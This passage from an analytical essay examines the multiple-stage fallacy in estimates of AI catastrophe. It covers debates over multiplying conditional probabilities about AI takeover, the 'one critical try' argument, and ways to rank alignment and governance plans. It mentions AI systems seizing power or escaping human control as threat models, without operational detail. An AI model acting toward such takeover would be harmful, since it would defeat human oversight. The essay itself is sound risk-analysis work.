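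This is consistent with Soares's criticism of Carlsmith, where he also argued that one underlying force drives the whole list. It also means that the length of his list has very little effect on his estimate of more than 90% for ruin, which depends on how likely humanity is to be competent and on whether survival requires competence. Soares gives no separate number for the likelihood of competence, and his concession about good technical solutions leaves some doubt about whether survival requires it. If an incompetent humanity had a 10% chance of finding alignment easy enough to survive anyway, the total chance of survival in the example would rise from about 4% to about 14%.

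He mentioned a few other ways humanity might be saved, such as his whole framework being wrong or people copying human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. He thought the most important variable was whether humanity would soon become much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

Soares also suspected that technical people, who can see that their own field is in disarray, assume that policy people have things under control, and that policy people assume the same about technical people. So if an estimator gives the highest probabilities to assumptions about the subjects they know least, those probabilities may reflect ignorance of the problems.

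### Two dozen changes

In a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, the pessimist Doomimir raises the same objection to the optimist Simplicia. He divides the future into "Before", when AI systems are weaker than people and people can correct them, and "After", when people can't. Simplicia hopes that good behavior in thorough tests Before will carry over, just as engineers on land build machines that work in submarines. Doomimir asks her to suppose that two dozen things change in between. He argues that even if developers foresee three quarters of them, some of the solutions will fail on the first try, and the unforeseen changes will still be there.

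Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy. If each of 24 conditions has a probability of 0.95 and they are independent, they all hold 29% of the time. If the correct answer were 0.9, each condition would need a probability of about 0.996, which hardly anyone would dare to assign. She says a person could have used the same method to show that image generators were impossible, because a generator has to get hands, birds and pleasing compositions right, all on the first attempt. But image generators exist, and these problems aren't independent.

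Doomimir calls it a stupid question and doesn't answer it. Simplicia, still wanting an answer, turns to the audience.

The image example suggests a common cause, which is how well training carries over to new situations. Suppose it carries over well with probability 0.9. If it does, each of the 24 changes is harmless with probability 0.999, and if it doesn't, each is harmless with probability 0.5. Each change then has a 0.95 chance of being harmless overall, as in Simplicia's example, but all 24 are harmless 88% of the time instead of 29%. If training carries over well with probability only 0.3, the chance that all 24 are harmless is 29% again. So an estimator learns little from the number of changes without a view on that one probability.

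Simplicia understates Doomimir's case in one respect by treating all 24 changes alike. In his version, developers have prepared nothing for six of them. If the 18 prepared solutions each work with probability 0.95, and each of the six unforeseen changes has an even chance of being harmless, the probability that all 24 go well is about 0.6%, again assuming independence. The six unforeseen changes account for most of the reduction.

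One reader of the dialogue wrote that there is also a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the idea that the chain rule is false. The same reader also treated success or failure at earlier stages as evidence about the next one. A team that noticed and fixed problems A, B and C after each one occurred is less likely to prevent problem D before it occurs. There is more reason for hope if the team prevented every small problem in advance, or if the systems never had small problems.

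This distinction matters for any condition that requires developers to cope with problems. Three repaired failures show that developers can repair failures, but they also count as three failures of prevention, and only prevention is possible in After. The rule behind Silver's revised estimate can be used to roughly estimate the difference. After s successes in n attempts, it puts the chance of another success at (s + 1)/(n + 2). A team that prevented none of three problems has an estimated 20% chance of preventing the next one, compared with 80% for a team that prevented all three.

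Another reply gave a reason to expect the 24 changes to share a common cause. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human choices, so they pick up a good deal of decent behavior in the process. But the same reader added that imitation limits them to roughly human ability. If so, this common cause may stop operating at about the point where After begins.

### Having only one try

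Yudkowsky came closest to a later answer in May 2026 with *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The essay argues from projects that allowed only one real attempt. It doesn't mention Simplicia's question or multiply any probabilities.

One was the Viking 1 lander, which was designed to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery accidentally overwrote the software that aimed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The error had cut off the radio link needed to correct it, and nobody could repair the lander in person. Another was Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that NASA lost contact with in its eleventh month of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had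 leaked past a valve, built up in the lines during the long flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics and had flown earlier probes, but no test on Earth reproduced eleven months without gravity.

Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications of the 1930s. The French left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected any attack there to be slow enough for their troops to arrive in time, and in 1940 the German army came through it. France could lose many skirmishes and recover, but it could not lose the war and try again. He argues that, similarly, developers can make harmless mistakes with weak AI systems but get only one attempt at the change to systems capable of killing everyone. Any theory they rely on must come from experiments that were safe to fail, and that safety makes the experiments different from the real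 case. He thinks this difference is far greater than the one between a NASA test chamber and space.

This avoids Simplicia's objection, because Yudkowsky needs only one unforeseen fault, not 24 independent ones. But it replaces the product of probabilities with a comparison to other first attempts, and he gives no probability for it. Viking 1 had worked for six years before the update, and some probes succeed on their first flight. One reader noted that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them usually wins. Another thought the essay showed that alignment could be extremely hard, which is weaker than Yudkowsky's claim that ruin is nearly certain.

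Christiano made the main case against this way of thinking in 2022. He complained that Yudkowsky often treated "you have to get alignment right on the first critical try" as if it meant "you can't learn anything from earlier failures". Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal by trial and error, as they do in other fields. Carlsmith similarly argued that developers can learn from failures that don't end the world and might catch AI systems in an early attempt to seize power. In the 2026 essay Yudkowsky says that he never denied the value of earlier tests, only that they would be enough. A reader defending him compared the critics to someone who hears a painter ask whether this month's sales will cover the rent and replies that selling paintings brings in money.

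A small calculation shows where Yudkowsky and Christiano differ. Suppose a plan needs three things to work, each with a 0.3 chance on any one attempt. With a single attempt at each, the plan has a 0.027 chance of success and looks like it needs several miracles. If developers can make four independent attempts at each, each has a 0.76 chance of working and the plan has a 0.44 chance. Yudkowsky objects that developers get only one attempt at the last step, using the method on a system that could kill everyone, which lowers the plan's chance to 0.17. If lessons from the earlier attempts raise the chance at that step from 0.3 to 0.6, as Christiano might hope, the plan's chance rises to 0.35.

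One reader who discussed *Irretrievability* reached much the same conclusion, that the two sides disagree about how much transfers from safe tests to the dangerous case, and that historical analogies can't settle the question. This reader also described why some researchers see a possible route to success whether a kind of misalignment appears early or late. If it appears early, people can study it in weak systems, and if it appears late, they can get a lot of useful work out of AI systems first. The lessons from weak systems might not carry over to stronger ones, though.

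Christiano also disagreed with Yudkowsky's claim that worlds which survive already have a written, public plan without gaping holes. He thought that most worlds have no such plan, whether or not they survive. He didn't claim that our world had a plan with an acceptably high chance of working, but he expected that if alignment is hard, whatever people end up doing won't closely follow any plan that exists today. Another participant pointed out that the Wright brothers' plan for building an airplane wouldn't have met Yudkowsky's standard either. Yudkowsky's supporters reply that the Wright brothers could crash and try again. Someone who agrees with Christiano can multiply out a very low probability for every existing plan and still be fairly hopeful, because they think success would most likely come from some other approach.

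### Five stages to a low risk

The most explicit recent dispute over the fallacy concerns an argument for optimism. The pseudonymous philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The blogger listed five ways that humanity might escape and estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed.

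| Way of escaping | Chance that it works | Chance of catastrophe still remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces aligned systems | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers find better alignment methods | 70% | 8.1% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the systems down | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems can't defeat humanity anyway | 20% | 2.6% |

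Bentham's Bulldog considered 2.6% alarmingly high, more than the risk of dying in a car accident, and urged readers to work on alignment. The blogger also anticipated the charge of committing the multiple-stage fallacy, and replied that the estimate conditioned explicitly on the failure of each earlier escape and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. If Trump had survived three of Silver's stages, he would very likely have survived the others, but the blogger argued that everyone's death would be far from guaranteed even if AI systems were misaligned and there had been no warning.

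Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes good and that the blogger had avoided the most obvious errors. But he thought that saying "I am conditioning on the earlier stages" doesn't mean you have done it, and that the estimate showed all three parts of the fallacy.

Harms first objected to a remark that taking "the outside view" on each step leaves considerable uncertainty. He imagined someone who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence year by year for a century, knows nothing about 2093, and writes down 99% for it because that feels reasonable. Doing this for every year gives a 63% chance of ruin. He argued that a person who splits an outcome into specific conditional worlds has to imagine each one and can't fill in a generic number. The example is fair, and it shows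 that the error can raise an estimate of risk as easily as lower it. One reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay used almost the same multiplication in earnest, arguing that every new superintelligent system is another critical try, so the risk from each must shrink quickly or a failure will eventually come.

Harms's best evidence concerns the second and third rows. The blogger's reasons for expecting better alignment methods included using reinforcement learning (training with rewards) to direct a system's drives, and training the system in many environments. But the third row applies only in worlds where ordinary training has already failed, so those reasons should count for much less there. Harms suggested merging the two rows into one with a 91% chance of success. Merging alone doesn't change the estimate, because 0.3 × 0.3 is the same 9% chance of failure. The estimate changes only if removing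 the repeated reasons lowers the 70% for better methods. At 40% the final risk would be 5.2%, and at 20% it would be 6.9%.

Harms later corrected his account of the second row. He had taken it to be about training on human ratings alone, but another reader pointed out that Bentham's Bulldog probably meant ordinary alignment methods in general, and Harms accepted this after checking with the blogger. The correction weakens his complaint that companies may not rely on human ratings by then, but it makes the overlap between the second and third rows worse, because more of the methods in the third row would already have failed in the second.

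He also noticed that the third row combines several conditions. For better methods to save humanity, researchers must find them in time, and developers must use them in every AI system that matters, even if they lose ground to competitors. If finding them, finding them in time and getting everyone to use them each had a 0.8 chance, the row's probability would be 51% instead of 70%, and the final risk would be 4.2%. Although he criticizes multiplying, splitting the row this way is consistent with Carlsmith's view that an argument should appear exactly as conjunctive as it is. But optimists can be expected to split their critics' conditions in the same way.

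The missing routes change the total more than any of these corrections. The five rows cover only systems that are misaligned by accident. Harms listed deliberate misuse, a single rogue system among many aligned ones, and a gradual loss of human control through competition. Bentham's Bulldog gave misuse an 8% chance in the same review, three times the result of the five stages. Adding the two brings the total to about 10%, before counting the other routes or any that nobody has thought of.

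Harms's remaining charge, that the blogger's numbers are too near the middle, is harder to support. The result is so low because the blogger gives the second, third and fourth escapes only 30%, 30% and 40% chances of failing. If shading toward the middle had affected these numbers, the true figures would be lower still, and so would the risk. Harms believes the three numbers should be much higher because he disagrees about AI. He thinks current systems look friendly only because they are too weak to do real harm, while Bentham's Bulldog thinks training has mostly worked so far. For a 90% risk, each of the five escapes would need about a 98% chance of failing, and only an argument about AI could justify numbers that high.

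## Using the product to compare and choose plans

Product scores can go wrong in so many ways that a person choosing between alignment plans might reasonably refuse to calculate one, as Yudkowsky recommends.

### Whether to multiply at all

He called multiplying through a list of stages "a doomed methodology". In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a copy of his post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he says he had never reasoned this way himself. He argued that if even Silver couldn't make the method work, nobody else should try. The comparison with Silver is fair in one respect, because Silver was multiplying educated guesses and we have only educated guesses to multiply for an alignment plan.

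A commenter on Carlsmith's 2021 draft had a different worry, that an author feels less pressure to find out what is wrong with a step when it can stay in the argument at 65%. In a strict proof, the step would have to be certain. The commenter couldn't think of any great insight that had come from assigning probabilities to six steps, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached surprising conclusions by examining one short argument from many angles until its flaws appeared.

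Carlsmith replied that he had a humbler aim. He wanted to evaluate an argument that people were already spending a lot of money on, in enough detail that others could say where they disagreed. He repeated his warning that it can be hard to see how much a claim requires when it isn't split into steps. In his view, Bostrom's own book *Superintelligence* also makes an argument with several steps but gives no probabilities, leaving readers unsure how likely Bostrom thinks doom is.

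He also doubted that people who rejected his total would accept his probabilities and object only to multiplying them. That has mostly proved right. Soares criticized the method at length but also gave much higher numbers for most of the conditions. Kokotajlo came closest to being an exception, since his direct estimate was well above his product.

Another commenter, who had forecasting experience, said that better forecasters often split questions into steps, though this commenter had never used more than about four. The commenter thought splitting works in geopolitics because people overestimate the chance that a suggestive event, such as a border clash, will lead to a dramatic one, such as a war. Splitting the question lowers the estimate, which moves it in the right direction.

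Multiplying pulls estimates down, which helps when direct guesses are too high. The experiments on compound bets suggest that direct guesses about long chains usually are too high, and people who write plans have reasons to be hopeful about them. Somewhat underestimating a safety plan's chance of success also tends to make people more careful, while underestimating the chance of a catastrophe tends to reassure them. But underestimating a good plan can lead people to abandon it for a worse one.

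A reader of the Doomimir dialogue joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" and thought that many people had remembered the name but forgotten the mistakes behind it. Planners can correct those mistakes and still multiply the probabilities.

People who refuse to multiply can still judge plans by how much they require. Bensinger's version of Yudkowsky's advice, for example, is that an idea should need at most one miracle, which means counting conditions. Counting is cruder than multiplying because it treats every condition on the list as equally unlikely.

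### When the ranking reverses

Dickens prefers plans with few conditions, but he says the probability that all of a plan's conditions hold is what really matters. Having fewer conditions generally makes that probability higher, he says, though not always. Suppose plan A needs four conditions at 0.85 each and plan B needs eight at 0.93 each. Plan A has fewer conditions, but the product of its probabilities is 0.52, while plan B's is 0.56.

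Plan B's lead is fragile, because the estimator made eight judgments for it and only four for plan A.

| Change to every probability | Plan A (four conditions) | Plan B (eight conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Lower by 0.02 | 0.475 | 0.470 |
| Lower by 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Move one seventh of the way to 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Raise by 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.85 |

Lowering every probability by 0.02 is enough to put plan A ahead. A consistent bias affects both plans, but it doesn't cancel out when their lists of assumptions have different lengths. Lowering each probability by 0.05 reduces plan A's score by about a fifth and plan B's by more than a third.

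The remedy is to describe both plans at the same level of detail before giving any numbers. If the estimator merges plan B's eight conditions into four pairs, each pair has a probability of about 0.865. An estimator who then judges each pair 0.05 too low gets 0.44 for plan B and 0.41 for plan A, which ranks them correctly. The estimator has to merge the conditions before estimating their probabilities, because multiplying two estimates that are already too low preserves the errors.

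Both scores must also refer to the same outcome. Someone who scored Google's plan on avoiding severe harm from human-level systems and a rival plan on reaching aligned superintelligence would favor Google's plan for no good reason.

The estimator should also report a range instead of a single figure. With errors of up to 0.05 either way, the merged version of plan B scores between 0.44 and 0.70 and plan A between 0.41 and 0.66. These ranges overlap almost completely, but if the same person judged both plans with the same bias, the low scores should be compared with each other and the high scores with each other. Plan B leads in both comparisons. With the original eight conditions, plan A leads at the low end and plan B at the high end, so the choice depends on whether the estimator tends to guess too high or too low.

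Comparing plans can also be easier than scoring them, because any condition that both plans need equally cancels out. Suppose two plans both need ten years before superintelligence arrives. If they get that long, one has a 0.7 chance of working and the other 0.5. One estimator puts the chance of getting ten years at 0.8, so the plans score 0.56 and 0.40. Another puts it at 0.3, so they score 0.21 and 0.15. The first plan is 1.4 times as likely to succeed in both cases, so the two estimators can agree on the better plan without agreeing on when superintelligence will arrive. The condition doesn't cancel out if one of the plans would change how much time there is.

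### Four scenarios without a product

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They favor an "Off Switch", a plan to buy time by building the laws, institutions and technical means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, then imposing a halt that could last decades. In a "US National Project", the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development elsewhere. "Light-Touch" continues today's largely private development. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries keep AI progress slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

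They give no probabilities. They rate each scenario low, medium or high on four risks.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Bad lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship.

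The halt is rated at least as safe as every other scenario in every column. Anyone who accepts the ratings will therefore rank it as the least risky, whatever numbers they attach to "low" and "high", and multiplying would add nothing. But the ratings alone don't determine the order of every pair. Light-Touch has more risk of misuse than the National Project and less risk of war. If low, medium and high mean 5%, 20% and 50%, and the risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.16 for Light-Touch and 0.12 for the National Project. If high means 30% instead, the order reverses, with 0.31 for Light-Touch and 0.33 for the National Project.

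The ratings also describe how dangerous each scenario would be once the world is in it, and leave out the chance of getting there. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among the halt's drawbacks and say that there isn't enough political will for one today, so for now they ask only that governments build the means to halt. A product score would have to include the chance of reaching each scenario, and for the halt that might be the lowest number on the list.

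Dickens read the paper as showing that the halt depends on the fewest conditions, while acknowledging that the paper doesn't present it that way. The paper can't support that count, because it has a table of failures only for the National Project. That table lists seven, any of which would stop the project from achieving its goals. There is no such table for the halt, though the paper raises enough difficulties with a halt to make one.

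| Failures listed for the National Project | Difficulties raised about a halt |
|---|---|
| The United States loses its lead | Key decision makers don't support it |
| Dangerous capabilities spread | Other countries carry on developing AI |
| Rivals go to war or sabotage the project | It starts too late |
| Hardware or software limits stop progress | Governments can't find or monitor enough of the chips |
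| The AI systems are misaligned | Better algorithms make unmonitored chips sufficient |
| The project gains no decisive advantage | A change of government ends it |
| Officials seize power, or politics prevents the systems' use | Authorities abuse their control of computing |

At this level of detail the lists are equally long, so the case for the halt depends on how likely each entry is and how bad it would be. Both lists also need to cover failures to reach the same goal. A halt alone doesn't produce aligned superintelligence, and Barnett and Scher call it "not a complete strategy". If the goal is aligned superintelligence, the second list needs another entry, that researchers fail to solve alignment during the halt. If the goal is only to avoid catastrophe, hitting hardware limits doesn't belong on the first list, because a project that hits them never builds a superintelligence to lose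 control of.

The chance of a good outcome after a plan fails can matter more than the product. Suppose a campaign for a halt has a 0.2 chance of success, a halt has a 0.9 chance of ending well, and a failed campaign leaves the world with the same 0.3 chance of a good outcome it had before. Suppose the National Project has a 0.4 chance of ending well and leaves only a 0.05 chance if it fails. The products are 0.18 and 0.40, but the total chances of a good outcome are 0.42 and 0.43. These numbers are invented, and a failed campaign might do some damage. But the paper argues that much of the work for an Off Switch, such as tracking chips and protecting models from theft, would be useful in the other scenarios too.

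Listing a plan's requirements also reveals weaknesses that the ratings hide. Light-Touch could end well in three ways: one country gains a decisive lead, defensive technology outpaces weapons, or governments sign a verifiable agreement. According to the paper, all three need alignment to be fairly easy and defenses to hold against rogue actors. If these two requirements are independent and each has a 0.5 chance of being met, Light-Touch has at most a 0.25 chance of success, however many good endings are possible.

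Threat of Sabotage has a different weakness, because two of its requirements conflict. Security at AI projects must be good enough to keep terrorists out but poor enough for rival governments to get in.

### Finding the condition to work on

A list of a plan's assumptions can show where to direct effort even when nobody trusts the product of their probabilities. Suppose a plan has three independent conditions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.405. Raising the last probability by 0.05 brings the product to 0.446, while raising either of the others by 0.05 brings it only to 0.428. The gain equals the size of the improvement times the product of the other conditions' probabilities, so the same improvement adds most when it is made to the least likely condition.

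Most errors that distort the product don't change which condition is rated weakest. If an estimator shades every probability toward the middle, the product will be wrong, but the same condition will usually still have the lowest probability. Estimators whose products differ tenfold may also agree on which condition is weakest.

The calculation compares equal improvements, but the weakest condition may be hard to improve. Raising it by less than about 2.8 percentage points would increase the product less than raising one of the others from 0.9 to 0.95. If nobody knows how to make governments cooperate, for example, a researcher may achieve more by improving a test that already works fairly well.

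The weakest condition is also less urgent to improve if the plan can survive without it. Suppose that when the 0.5 condition fails and the others hold, things still work out 80% of the time. Raising that condition's probability by 0.05 then adds less than one percentage point to the chance of success, while raising one of the others by the same amount adds about four. And if several conditions depend on the same cause, work on that cause may make all of them more likely.

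### When every condition is probably true

Reviewers who dislike product scores may instead accept a plan if each of its conditions is more likely true than false. American civil courts seem to use the same rule, requiring a plaintiff to show that each element of a claim is more likely true than not. The rule has troubled legal scholars for decades because a plaintiff can win with a claim that is probably false. In a negligence case, the elements are that the defendant breached a duty, that the breach caused harm, and that the plaintiff suffered damages. If the evidence gives each element an independent probability of 0.6, the plaintiff wins even though the probability that all three are true is only 0.216.

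Scholars call this the conjunction problem. Some have proposed changing the rules of probability or keeping probability theory out of legal fact-finding altogether. Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, think neither is necessary. They develop the legal scholar Dale Nance's 1986 point that proof of each element can logically be necessary without being sufficient, so that the claim as a whole must also meet the standard of proof. They find that most jurisdictions' jury instructions fit this reading, although special verdict forms leave some ambiguity.

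The same distinction applies to alignment plans. If a reviewer wants a plan that is more likely than not to succeed, one indispensable condition with a probability below 0.5 is enough to reject it. A plan can still fall short when every condition is above 0.5. Three independent, equally likely conditions need a probability of about 0.79 each to give the plan an even chance, and eight need about 0.92 each.

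Dependence between the elements of a claim makes the requirement easier to meet. Schwartz and Sober argue that scholars have exaggerated the problem by treating the elements as independent. Evidence that a driver ran a red light, for instance, supports both the conclusion that the driver was careless and the conclusion that the carelessness caused the crash. If the first element has a probability of 0.6 and the next two have 0.9 and 0.95 once the earlier ones are true, the whole claim has a probability of 0.51. Similarly, a reviewer of an alignment plan can accept modest probabilities for the first assumptions if there are good reasons to assign much higher ones to the later assumptions.

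Schwartz and Sober also say they know of no studies suggesting that juries give verdicts to undeserving plaintiffs in this way, and they advise against reforming the rules until someone finds evidence of harm. This is less reassuring about plans than about juries, because juries hear one connected story about past events, while a plan's conditions concern different subjects and mostly lie in the future. A plan may also need to meet a standard far higher than 0.5, as in the safety argument whose seven parts each had to reach about 99.3%.

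A court that rejects a claim also leaves the defendant alone, whereas AI development continues in some other way after a reviewer rejects an alignment plan, and Barnett and Scher consider the present course extremely unsafe. If developers could wait, a plan with a 0.3 chance of success would be far too weak to justify switching on a dangerous system. It may still be the best plan to work on if every other option, including doing nothing, has a 0.2 chance. Deciding whether to switch on the system requires a minimum standard, while choosing which plan to work on requires only a ranking, so a score that is good enough for one decision may be useless for the other.

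### Reading someone else's score

A reader who finds a product score in an essay or a company's plan can check most of it with a calculator.

- Find the outcome and the date that the score refers to. If the author gives neither, don't compare it with any other score.
- Suppose that each entry in turn is false. If the plan could still succeed fairly often, the score is too low, unless the author added those cases afterwards.
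- Look for things the plan needs that the list omits. These make the score too high.
- Check what the later numbers assume. An author who really allowed for the earlier conditions can usually say which numbers changed and why.
- Look for entries that conflict, which can make the score too high.
- Work out the average probability behind the score by taking its *n*th root, where *n* is the number of conditions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% from ten conditions implies an average of about 0.58. Ask whether conditions like these really fail that often.
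- Read the argument for the lowest number first, because that number lowers the product most.
- Raise every number by 0.05, stopping at 1, and then lower every number by 0.05. If the author's conclusion holds both times, a small bias probably didn't produce it.
- Ask whether the author made a direct estimate before multiplying. One made afterwards is likely to repeat the product.
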